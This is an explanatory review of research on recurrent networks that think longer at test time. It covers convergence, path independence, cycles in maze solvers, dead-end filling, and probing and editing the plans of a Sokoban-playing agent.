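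Bansal and colleagues ran a prefix-sum network for 50 iterations on a 48-bit string, then flipped one input bit. A flip changes the correct output at every position from that bit onwards, and the recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end. A correction that travels along the string at a steady speed would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the earlier observation that the bits settle in order, although no network made of local layers could keep spreading the correction faster and faster.

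They also plotted the step size, which shrank in networks with recall and grew rapidly in those without it. They concluded that their networks converge to a fixed point, but later work found maze networks that keep giving the right answer while their state keeps changing.

### Convergence by design

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, built convergence into the architecture. They found that layers in networks with recall usually had spectral norms above 1. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, so the state could grow at every iteration until the numbers overflowed.

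Their solution was to build a block that brings any two states closer together, by a factor K below 1. This K, the Lipschitz constant, is the same quantity as L in the earlier discussion of step size, and it guarantees a single fixed point for each input. It requires three changes:

- Each convolution acting on the state has its weights divided by their spectral norm.
- The activation functions never increase the distance between two values.
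- A weighted average of the old state and the block's output replaces their sum, because a sum can stretch distances even if neither part does.

Recall needs no constraint, since it adds the same amount to both states and leaves their distance unchanged.

K should also be close to 1. An effect that passes through 100 iterations shrinks to at most K¹⁰⁰ of its original size, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for K = ½ but 0.37 for K = 0.99. A block that converged quickly would therefore lose information from distant parts of the input.

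The guarantee is only approximate if the norm is calculated from the convolution's weights arranged as a matrix, as in the paper's measurements of earlier networks. For example, a filter with three equal weights of 0.577 has a norm of 1 by this measure, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.73.

Bear and colleagues trained 30 constrained networks and 30 with ordinary recall, all with only 32 channels, compared with 400 in the earlier work on prefix sums. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the constrained networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but only 2 of the others did. The constraint made small networks far more reliable to train, but it did not raise the best accuracy on chess. Constrained networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones.

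They also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With training on 15 cities and testing on 30, the average tour had length 6.02, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.50 for going to the nearest unvisited city each time. So a network designed to converge can still give worse answers than a simple rule. A shrinking step size in such a network isn't evidence of learning either, because the constraint that makes it converge would shrink the steps even with random weights.

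### Choosing when to stop

Another response to overthinking is to stop at the right iteration, which is hard to identify at test time because the correct answers are unknown. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a second task whose answers are always known. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a recurrent network to identify both the object and the rotation. At test time, they measured rotation accuracy after each of up to 100 iterations and took the object labels from the iteration where it peaked.

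The networks were trained on small photographs with slight noise and tested on 15 kinds of severe corruption. The best recurrent network averaged 52.5 percent accuracy at the chosen iterations, close to the 52.9 percent possible at the best ones. A feed-forward network scored 39.6 percent. Another version of the recurrent network learned when to halt, with a penalty for long runs. It stopped after two iterations and still scored 50.4 percent, so most of the advantage over the feed-forward network did not come from how the iterations were chosen. The method also depends on rotation being a good proxy for classification. For one corrupted picture of a cat, the network misjudged the rotation while its confidence in the correct label kept rising.

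In the same experiments, the step size of one recurrent network fell towards zero after more than 20 iterations even though the loss kept growing. The small remaining steps must have added up and spoiled the answers.

Viakhirev and colleagues show that the decoded answer can never change if the lengths of all remaining steps add up to less than the distance from the current state to the nearest state with a different answer. Among 164 of their training runs that had learned the task, 17 had states that clearly settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy through extra iterations. Of the runs whose states drifted, 22 percent lost more than 10 points. A wrong answer that meets the condition can't change either. When they removed the part of the block that passes information along the rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku, the network settled more strongly than any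 other version but solved no puzzles.

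## Equilibrium models whose end state does not depend on the start

Prefix-sum and maze networks run for a chosen number of iterations, and researchers check afterwards whether the state has settled. In a deep equilibrium model, settling is part of the definition. As *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) explains, the output is a state h* that satisfies

h* = F(h*, x)

The output is therefore a fixed point of the block, and any method that finds one can compute it. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the simplest method, which starts from zero and applies F until the step size falls below a tolerance. Faster solvers find a root of F(h, x) − h. The original models used Broyden's method, which approximates Newton's method without computing the full Jacobian. Anderson's method, which combines several recent states into the next guess, has since become popular because it requires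 less computation.

A solver, like the search for fixed points, can end at a point where iteration would not. In the one-bit memory, Newton's method started at 0.1 moves to −0.002 and then converges to 0, the unstable fixed point.

Training needs only the end state. If w is a weight of the block and J is the Jacobian at h*, differentiating both sides of the definition gives

dh*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w

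For example, the halving loop can be written as h → wh + ½ with w = ½, so that h* = 1. Here J = ½ and ∂F/∂w = h* = 1, so the derivative of h* with respect to w is 1/(1 − ½) = 2. Raising w to 0.51 moves the fixed point to about 1.02, which matches this derivative. The formula does not use the states that the solver passed through. Computing the inverse takes a lot of computation when the state is large, so later methods approximate it or leave it out.

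### Path independence instead of a unique fixed point

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) asked in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* what allows equilibrium models to use extra iterations on harder inputs. They use the term broadly, to include networks with input injection that simply iterate and learn by ordinary backpropagation.

They hypothesised that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones, which reach the same long-run behaviour from every start, make better use of extra iterations. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function is path independent because it reaches the bottom from anywhere, and a harder problem just needs more steps. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its starting state, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

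The definition allows the long-run behaviour to be a limit cycle as well as a fixed point. The flipping loop for √2 meets the definition because every start other than zero leads to the same cycle.

The constrained networks of Bear and colleagues are path independent by design. Anil and colleagues left their networks unconstrained because it was unclear whether such a constraint would limit what the networks could learn, but many still became path independent through training.

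*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that if the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, the fixed point is independent of the starting state, but only locally. This is not enough for path independence, because a network can have more than one such point. The one-bit memory, for example, has two.

### The asymptotic alignment score

When Bansal and colleagues moved a state from one maze to another, they checked whether the network still solved the second maze. Anil and colleagues turned the same swap into a measure that needs no correct answers, the asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, it works as follows:

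1. Start both runs from the state used in training, often zero, and run them to their end states a₁ and a₂.
2. Swap the end states. Run x₁ again from a₂, and x₂ again from a₁, to get new end states b₁ and b₂.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between a₁ and b₁ and between a₂ and b₂, and take the average.

Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The loop h → ½h + ½x converges to x from any starting state, so the swap doesn't change the result and the score is 1. The loop h → h + x retains its starting state in full. After ten iterations from zero, its states are (10, 0) and (0, 10). After the swap and ten more iterations, both runs are at (10, 10), and the score is 0.71. Since a loop that fully retains its starting state can score 0.71, an intermediate score is hard to interpret as a degree of path independence.

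The score uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it can be used to compare networks whose states differ in scale. But a network that ended at (1, 0) from one start and (5, 0) from another would also get a perfect score.

The square-root loops show two more ways the score can mislead. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 9, the numbers whose roots we want, and both runs start from 1. The Newton loop ends at 1.41 and 3, and returns to the same values after the swap. It scores 1 although it is not path independent, because the swap never gives it a negative start. The flipping loop is path independent, but after 11 iterations it is at −1.41 and −3, and 11 more from the swapped states bring it to 1.41 and 3. Its score is −1, even though the cycles are the same from either start and only the phase differs. With ten iterations per run, the score would be 1.

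Anil and colleagues checked for the first kind of error by searching for starting states that would lead a network to a different end state. They tested 500 13×13 mazes and 500 64-bit prefix sums.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
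| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The scores stayed high under the search, which is good evidence that they did not depend on a lucky choice of starts. The contrast with the other two networks is less clear because those networks ran only until their accuracy was highest, at most 12 iterations on mazes and 11 on prefix sums, while the path-independent networks had up to 500 iterations to recover from a bad start.

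### Scores and accuracy on harder inputs

Anil and colleagues compared the score with accuracy on five tasks. Their detailed analysis covers prefix sums and mazes, with training on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes as before. The other tasks were:

- recognising heavily blurred digits after training on slightly blurred ones;
- inverting matrices that are more sensitive to small errors than those in training;
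- copying the values on the edges of a graph, with larger graphs at test time.

For prefix sums, they trained 12 networks for each combination of solver and gradient method, varying the learning rate, the number of training iterations and whether the weights were normalised. They ran each network for 512 solver steps on strings of 16 to 256 bits. Networks with higher path-independence scores were more accurate, both overall and at each length. When limited to the number of solver steps used in training, every network did badly on the longer strings. Path-dependent networks, which had low scores, often overthought, losing accuracy with more solver steps even on string lengths seen in training. The other tasks showed the same general pattern.

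This correlation does not establish that path independence causes the better performance. For instance, a learning rate that makes training more stable could improve the score and the accuracy separately. The score also may not be the best predictor, since it never ranked first when Zhang and colleagues compared several measures on looped transformers.

### Raising and lowering path independence

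Anil and colleagues therefore took 12 of the prefix-sum configurations and retrained them with one change at a time:

- **Random starts.** About half the examples in each batch started from zero and the rest from random noise. They kept the zero starts because the network starts from zero at test time.
- **Random budget.** The number of iterations varied during training, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the other six.
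- **Alignment penalty.** For each example, the network ran from three random starts, and the loss increased when the end states pointed in similar directions.

Random starts and random budgets raised the score and the accuracy, both on the string lengths used in training and on longer strings, while the penalty lowered both measures. Some networks trained with random starts and only six iterations were inaccurate after six iterations at test time, but with more iterations they became perfect on 32-bit strings and nearly perfect on 64-bit strings.

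This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the other training settings stayed the same, so differences in learning rate or normalisation cannot explain the change. Accuracy also rose and fell with the score, which strengthens the evidence further. But each intervention changes more than path independence. A random budget directly trains the network to give good answers after different numbers of iterations, and random starts expose it to many more states. The penalty opposes the main objective, since a network that gives the same correct answer three times naturally tends to reach similar end states. The experiments show that training for path independence helps on this task, but they do not establish that path independence itself is the reason.

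In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tested random starts on harder puzzles and measured how much the results depended on the start. The table gives this dependence (lower is better) and the accuracy, both in percent, for 30×30 mazes and difficult Sudokus.

| Training | Maze dependence | Maze accuracy | Sudoku dependence | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | 28.60 | 44.9 | 3.58 | 84.8 |
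| Random starts | 3.73 | 68.6 | 0.10 | 86.0 |
| Random starts and noise at each iteration | 1.33 | 82.2 | 0.13 | 86.4 |

On both tasks, random starts removed most of the end state's dependence on the start, but accuracy rose by 24 points on mazes and by only about one on Sudoku. The Sudoku network had already depended little on its start, so most of its errors must have had another cause. Both gains were measured with the same number of iterations and the same puzzle sizes as in training, so they don't test the original claim about extra iterations on harder inputs.

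Some path dependence can be useful. With 64 iterations, the fully modified Sudoku network solved 93.0 percent of the puzzles in a single run. Combining 128 runs from different random starts raised this to 99.8 percent. In a perfectly path-independent network, all 128 runs on a puzzle would have reached the same end state, so combining them would not have improved accuracy.

It is uncertain whether random starts help looped language models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* compared them with starting from the input representation. Random starts raised scores by more than a point on two benchmarks, including 3.3 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but lowered them by more than a point on four others. The comparison did not measure path independence or run the models beyond their training depth, so it is evidence against random starts as a general method, but not against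 the path-independence hypothesis.

### Path independence without a settled state

Anil and colleagues found that a network can be path independent while its state is still changing. They trained one maze network with an approximate gradient and another with the exact formula. On 9×9 mazes, with up to 40 solver steps, the first network had a final step size of 11.83 and the second 1.4. Their alignment scores were nevertheless 0.96 and 0.99, and both solved more than 99.9 percent of the mazes. On 25×25 mazes, with up to 400 solver steps, the step sizes fell below 0.02. A large step size at the training budget was therefore weak evidence about where the networks would end up.

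Some networks never settle on a single state. In appendix G, Anil and colleagues report that plain iteration entered a limit cycle on a considerable number of mazes and still gave the correct path. The cycles were small, with a distance between successive states of 0.9 percent of the state's length on 9×9 mazes, 0.49 percent on 13×13 and 1.5 percent on 25×25. Two states of equal length that differ by 1.5 percent have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, so a phase difference of one such step hardly affects the score, though a cycle as wide as the flipping loop's would affect it a great deal.

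One maze network was path independent with both plain iteration and Broyden's method, but its end state depended on the solver. The two solvers led to different limit cycles, although accuracy was above 99.9 percent with both.

Appendix F gives results on individual prefix-sum strings for the 12 networks trained with random starts. When the solver came close to a fixed point, the score was almost always high and the answer usually correct. Scores and accuracy were also high when the solver entered a limit cycle, even though its steps were larger. Low scores came mostly from strings on which the solver diverged, and accuracy on those strings was low. Anil and colleagues suggest using the score to check individual answers without labels. In these networks, such a check would mainly detect divergence, but unlike a step-size test, it would not reject correct answers on a limit cycle.

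### Path independent and wrong

The halving loop shows that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. Anil and colleagues' hypothesis excludes such cases by requiring the network to fit the training data, but that requirement constrains the network's end states only on inputs like those in training.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a maze network from Anil and colleagues that had been trained with random initial states and random iteration budgets. At every maze size, its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, which suggests that it had settled, but it made more mistakes on mazes larger than 59×59. It also failed on some 9×9 mazes, the size it was trained on. The starting square had always had a single exit in training, and accuracy at that size fell from 100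 to 94 percent when more exits were allowed.

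## Maze solvers that give the right answer without settling

Knutson and colleagues examined two maze networks. PI-Net, named after path independence, is the one that settled and still made mistakes. DT-Net, the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues, has input injection and was trained with the progressive loss. Both networks have 0.78 million parameters and were trained on the same 9×9 mazes. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net usually doesn't converge to a fixed point, although it was more accurate than PI-Net on large mazes. Bansal and colleagues had concluded from shrinking step sizes that networks like DT-Net do converge to one.

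### Why the state is free to move

DT-Net's latent state contains 128 numbers for each pixel of the maze. The readout produces two scores per pixel, one for "on the path" and one for "off the path", and the higher score decides the colour. Many states therefore give the same scores, and even more give the same picture. The set of states with the same output is called a fibre of the readout. The flipping loop for √2 has the readout |h|, so the fibre of the correct answer consists of √2 and −√2, and the state alternates between them.

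The loss depends only on the output, so training pushes the state towards the fibre of the correct answer, which is the set of states that decode to that answer. The progressive loss also rewards keeping the answer right over further iterations, so the state should stay in the fibre once it gets there. But the loss is the same everywhere within a fibre, so it doesn't penalise a state that keeps moving inside it. A constraint on the architecture, such as the one Bear and colleagues used, would prevent this movement.

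### Counting pieces and holes

Knutson and colleagues ran both networks on 100 mazes of each size and kept only the states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400, long after the networks had usually solved the maze. DT-Net's step size levelled off above zero on one 19×19 maze and kept rising and falling in a regular pattern on one 69×69 maze.

Knutson and colleagues plotted the states along the three directions in which they varied most, because step size alone doesn't identify the shape of the movement. A state moving in a straight line at constant speed also has a constant step size. In the 19×19 maze, the state alternated between two points. In the 69×69 maze, it alternated between two closed loops, landing a little further round each loop on each visit. DT-Net solved both mazes.

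To classify hundreds of runs without inspecting each plot, they used topological data analysis, which describes a shape by counting its pieces and holes:

1. Treat the 400 or so states as a cloud of points and ignore their order.
2. Choose a distance ε and join every two points that are at most ε apart. Fill in every triangle whose three corners are all joined, and do the same for the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions.
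3. Count the separate pieces, B₀, and the holes, B₁. These counts are called Betti numbers.
4. Repeat for other values of ε, and keep only the pieces and holes that persist over a wide range.

The last step is necessary because the counts at a single ε can mislead. At ε = 0, every distinct point is a separate piece. Once ε exceeds the width of the whole cloud, there is always one piece and no hole.

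Suppose a state moves around a circle of radius 1 by one degree per iteration. Neighbouring points are about 0.017 apart, so they join into a ring once ε reaches that distance. The hole lasts until ε is about 1.73, when triangles that span the circle fill it. The result is one piece and one hole, written [1, 1]. A fixed point gives [1, 0]. The flipping loop gives [2, 0], because its two states remain separate until ε reaches 2.83. A state that alternates between two distant circles gives [2, 2].

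These counts don't show how large a cycle is or which part of the state is moving. A state that stayed at one point for 200 iterations and then moved to another would also give [2, 0], so the step size is still needed to show that the state alternates. A slow drift in a straight line would give [1, 0], as a settled state does, but Knutson and colleagues also checked that the states they classed as settled stayed within 0.01.

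The table gives the number of mazes out of 100 with each result.

| Network | [B₀, B₁] | Meaning | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net | [1, 0] | Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net | [1, 1] | One loop | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net | [2, 0] | Two-point cycle | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| DT-Net | [2, 1] | Two pieces, one with a hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
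| DT-Net | [2, 2] | Two-loop cycle | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PI-Net | [1, 0] | Fixed point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The division between points and loops is less certain than it appears in the table. The table uses the version that Knutson and colleagues published in 2026, which reports 98 two-point cycles and 2 two-loop cycles at 49×49. An earlier version reported 73 and 25. The persistence threshold may explain the difference, since a small loop looks like a point if only large holes count. In both versions, DT-Net did not settle for any maze of 19×19 or larger.

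### Settling and accuracy

With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 1,000 test mazes with a dead-end start, 100 at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze but got some of them wrong. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the type of long-run behaviour does not seem to matter for accuracy.

DT-Net clearly shows that a network can be reliable without settling. The evidence that settling makes no difference is weaker, because it comes from two networks that were also trained differently, and DT-Net made no errors on these mazes, so there were none to compare with its type of cycle.

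The networks also run differently. DT-Net uses plain iteration, applying its block repeatedly, while PI-Net uses Broyden's method, a solver that can find a fixed point even where plain iteration would cycle. For example, reversing the sign of the one-bit memory's update gives the rule h → −1.5h + 0.5h³. Starting from 0.1, plain iteration ends up alternating between 1 and −1, but Newton's method, another solver, goes to 0, an unstable fixed point. Anil and colleagues report that networks trained with Broyden's method have difficulty finding fixed points under plain iteration. PI-Net settled every time with its solver, but it is therefore unclear whether it would also do so under plain iteration.

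The solver also affects accuracy. Broyden's method stores information from earlier steps, and the code released with PI-Net appeared to limit this storage to 40 steps. With that limit, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, which improved accuracy but required more memory. Some of the remaining errors on large mazes may therefore come from the solver rather than from what the network learned.

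DT-Net's cycles can also prevent a common stopping rule from working. The rule ends a run when the step size falls below a tolerance. On a two-point cycle, the step size never falls below a tolerance smaller than the distance between the points, so the network runs for its maximum number of iterations, even if the answer has been correct for thousands of them. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect a two-point cycle, but not necessarily a two-loop cycle, because the state moves along the loop during those two iterations. Stopping once the decoded answer stops changing would work for both, but it could also end a run during a temporary plateau.

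Cycles also cause a problem for training. The gradient formula for equilibrium models assumes that the state is at a fixed point, so it does not apply directly to a network that ends in a cycle.

### Filling in dead ends

Neither the accuracy curve nor the type of cycle identifies the method that DT-Net uses to solve mazes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* looks for it in the intermediate answers. This post, based on work from February 2023, describes a network of the same type, retrained on 9×9 mazes and run on one 33×33 maze. Plots of its output over 40 iterations suggested that it was using an algorithm known as dead-end filling:

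1. Find every open square, apart from the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour.
2. Fill in these squares as if they were walls.
3. Repeat until there are no such squares left.

Suppose a corridor runs from the start through squares a and b to the goal, with a side branch from b to c and then d. The first round fills d and the second fills c, which leaves only the path. This always works in a maze without loops, because every wrong turning leads to a dead end. The algorithm suits a convolutional network because whether to fill a square depends only on its neighbours, and all the side branches can shrink at the same time.

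*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the same rule in a recurrent network trained on loop-free mazes. *NeuralSolver* (2024) reports something similar for a recurrent network with a different design that had to choose the next move. Changes in that network's state appeared to start at the dead ends and spread from there. These are interpretations of plots, so they can suggest an algorithm but can't show how consistently a network follows it.

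Knutson and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale by comparing DT-Net's output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes. The mazes varied in size and number of loops. To create loops, the researchers started from a loop-free maze and removed each remaining wall between neighbouring squares with probability p, called the percolation. The two outputs were identical on 98.8 percent of the mazes, including many on which both were wrong.

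### Why shared errors are better evidence

A loop-free maze has only one path from start to goal, so every correct algorithm, including dead-end filling and breadth-first search, gives the same output. If DT-Net's output matches that of dead-end filling on such a maze, we can conclude that DT-Net solved it, but not which method it used.

Dead-end filling and breadth-first search give different outputs on mazes with loops. If we remove the wall between d and a in the earlier example, squares a, b, c and d form a loop. Each has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling leaves all four in its output. Breadth-first search would return only a and b, which are on the shortest path. DT-Net left the loops in its output, as dead-end filling does. There are many ways to get a large maze wrong, so a network using an unrelated method would be unlikely to match dead-end filling's incorrect output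 at every pixel.

Other procedures could also leave loops in the output. One would mark every square on any route from start to goal that never visits a square twice. When a side branch ends in a loop, dead-end filling keeps the loop and the corridor leading to it, but this procedure removes both. Removing walls at random often creates such loops, so the close agreement with dead-end filling is evidence against this alternative too. The overall figure of 98.8 percent includes loop-free mazes, where agreement means little, but agreement was nearly perfect across the full range of maze sizes and percolation values.

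PI-Net's outputs matched those of dead-end filling much less often, although they often looked similar, with a few segments missing. The comparison requires every pixel to match, so a small gap counts the same as a completely different answer. PI-Net may have learned a less accurate version of the same method, but the evidence for this is mostly visual.

Even for DT-Net, matching final outputs does not show that the network carries out the algorithm's steps. Knutson and colleagues use "emulate" to mean that the outputs agree. They distinguish this from agreement at each iteration, and cite some evidence for the latter from earlier work.

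The experiments in which Bansal and colleagues changed the state in the middle of a run suggest that the network does more than textbook dead-end filling, which only removes squares and never restores them. If dead-end filling started from the finished solution to another maze, the squares it needed could already be filled in, and it would then fail. The networks with recall still solved the new maze after such a swap, so they must be able to reopen squares by consulting the input again.

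### A start with more than one exit

In a second test, DT-Net failed on some mazes that dead-end filling can solve. The start was always at a dead end in training. When Knutson and colleagues chose it at random instead, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, a much larger drop than PI-Net's. Dead-end filling would solve all of these mazes, because it never fills in the start and it removes the branches that the extra exits from the start lead to.

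The 72 percent understates the problem, because some of the randomly chosen starts were still dead ends. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of exits rose from one to four, and extra iterations did not help. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes got larger. This suggests a problem near the start, because errors that arose while information spread through the maze should have become more common in larger mazes, where it has further to travel. Many of the errors in the paper's examples are in the start square or next to it, but others leave out large parts of the path.

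DT-Net may have learned to treat any open square next to the start as part of the path, which would have given the right answer on every training maze. Testing this explanation would require an intervention, such as changing the state around the start during a run and checking whether the rest of the solution changes as expected. The test with random starts does show that agreement on many mazes can hide a difference if none of them contain the relevant feature. The 98.8 percent figure supports the dead-end-filling interpretation only for mazes like those in the comparison, where the start was a dead end.

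A small change to a maze can also reduce accuracy more than a large one. DT-Net solved mazes with sides eleven times as long as those in training, but failed on many mazes of the original size after a small change to the start. High accuracy on larger mazes therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a general maze-solving algorithm.

### Training on mazes with loops

The failures on mazes with loops are partly due to the task. The networks had learned to mark the only path, but a maze with a loop may have several. A person would probably look for the shortest one, but the training data did not distinguish that goal from removing dead ends. Knutson and colleagues suggest this may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an objective that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere.

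To test whether more varied data would help, they trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with percolation values from 0 to 0.99. The new networks were a DT-Net, an IT-Net and an ordinary feed-forward network with 30 layers. They used IT-Net, a simpler equilibrium model, instead of PI-Net because PI-Net's training code was difficult to adapt. In the earlier test of long-run behaviour, IT-Net had settled on all 100 mazes at every size, as PI-Net had.

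Raising the percolation of the training mazes from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased average accuracy over all test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could be removed to make a loop, so at a percolation of 0.01 only about 15 percent of the training mazes contain one. Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different class of algorithm that can handle loops.

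But the networks also became worse at extending what they learned to larger mazes. When trained on mazes without loops, DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but this ability declined as the training mazes included more loops. Large mazes with loops are harder partly because the same percolation creates more loops in a larger maze. At a percolation of 0.01, a 9×9 maze has about 0.16 loops on average and a 29×29 maze has about 2. These extra loops do not explain the decline on loop-free mazes.

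DT-Net and IT-Net performed about equally well overall despite their different designs and training methods, which suggests that the training data mattered more than whether the network was built to reach a fixed point. Networks trained on varied mazes were more accurate on average, but their errors were less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm. The suggested switch to a new algorithm is therefore still a hypothesis, because the same rise in accuracy could come from a collection of rules that work mainly on mazes similar to those in training.

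## A Sokoban-playing network given extra steps before it moves

The evidence that DT-Net fills in dead ends comes mostly from comparing its outputs with those of an algorithm. The evidence is more direct for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers decoded its intended moves from the latent state, altered them, and traced some of the weights that produce them.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A network that needs many iterations to find a solution can therefore benefit from finishing them before it pushes a box.

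Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network, which they called DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is an LSTM built from convolutions, so its state contains a set of numbers for every square of the grid. The most studied version has three such layers and runs all three, in order, three times per move. Each run of the three layers is one iteration:

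h_t = F(F(F(h_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

Here t counts moves, and x_t is the encoded picture of the board. Within a move, the network is recurrent in depth with input injection, since every layer receives x_t at every iteration. It is also recurrent over time, because each move starts from the state left by the previous one.

The network is trained with reinforcement learning. It receives 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it places on a target, and loses 0.1 for each step. It has no simulator of the game and no built-in search, but the version trained by Guez and colleagues solved 99 percent of the test levels in the easiest set.

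### Solved levels by number of thinking steps

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 four-box levels. They then gave it thinking steps at the start of a level. In each step, the network receives the same board again and its chosen move is ignored. Because the input stays constant, six thinking steps amount to 18 extra iterations of recurrence in depth.

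The network solved 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty levels without extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, to a little over 80 percent, but beyond 16 steps the rate dropped slightly. (A later paper from the same group attributes the 4.7 percent gain to ten presentations of the first board.) Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

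This accuracy curve differs from those for mazes and prefix sums, where the readout gives the whole answer after any iteration. The Sokoban network runs all its extra iterations before the first move and still runs three more for every move, so the curve measures how the extra iterations affect a whole game.

The network's average accuracy drops only slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, whereas that of early maze networks collapsed, but the effects on individual levels can be larger. Among levels from other collections, Taufeeque and colleagues found one that the network solved with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more. Another needed at least 32, and a third needed 128.

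### Decoding the plan

To find out what changes during the thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the latent state. Their most useful probe takes the 192 numbers for one square and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Applying it to every square gives a map of arrows from boxes to targets, which they treat as the agent's plan.

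The probe had an F1 score of 86.4 percent on hard levels. F1 is high only if most predicted pushes happen and most pushes that happen were predicted. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Over the thinking steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan became longer and its F1 score rose.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise in a separately trained DRC agent. They held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 games and decoded its plan after each of the 15 iterations. The decoded plans for both the box pushes and the agent's own route scored higher with more iterations.

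The score measures agreement with what the agent later does, though Bush and colleagues interpret it as the quality of the plan. The agent's later actions may be wrong, and the curve would also rise if the agent gradually committed to a bad plan. Some rise is likely in any case, because later states lie closer to the behaviour they are compared with. A plot of each state's distance from the final state has a similar weakness. The increase in solved levels is the evidence that the plans improve and don't just become firmer.

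Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes on data that left out the first five steps of each game, because the plan was still forming during those steps. Some of the low early scores may therefore come from applying the probes to states unlike those they were trained on.

A decoded plan is also not evidence of recurrence, because a probe can decode one from a feed-forward network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained such a network on the same game, and a probe on its activations reached an F1 score of 84.5 percent. The network computes its plan afresh at every move, and the plan did not improve over successive moves. Unlike that network, the DRC improves its plan while its input stays constant.

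### Changing the plan

Both groups tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by editing the latent state. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a target value α. If the probe computes p · h, the new state is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

For example, with p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 28, the edit changes h to h′ = (4, 4), which raises the score from 3 to 28. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

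In 24,000 tests, the box moved in the chosen direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When a test counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock, the figure was 82.5 percent. This rule is more lenient, but reasonable if the network rejects bad pushes for other reasons. Editing the agent's own route worked much less often, 7.1 percent of the time on average and 20.7 percent under the lenient rule.

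Bush and colleagues tried to change behaviour over a whole game. They built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the state to mark the short route as unused and the first square of the long one as used. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes. The table gives the success rates in percent for 200 levels of each type.

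| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results are good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes find. However, the researchers repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single change to the plan would last. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stopped forcing a poor plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one and followed that. Like the maze networks that recovered from a swapped state, the DRC can replace what its state contains by processing the input again.

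### Acting before the plan is complete

Taufeeque and colleagues propose that thinking steps help because they let the plan develop before the agent makes a move it cannot undo. In one example, the agent without thinking steps first pushes box C one square to the right, then blocks box B while pushing box A towards its target. With six thinking steps, it pushes A first, which leaves room for B and then C.

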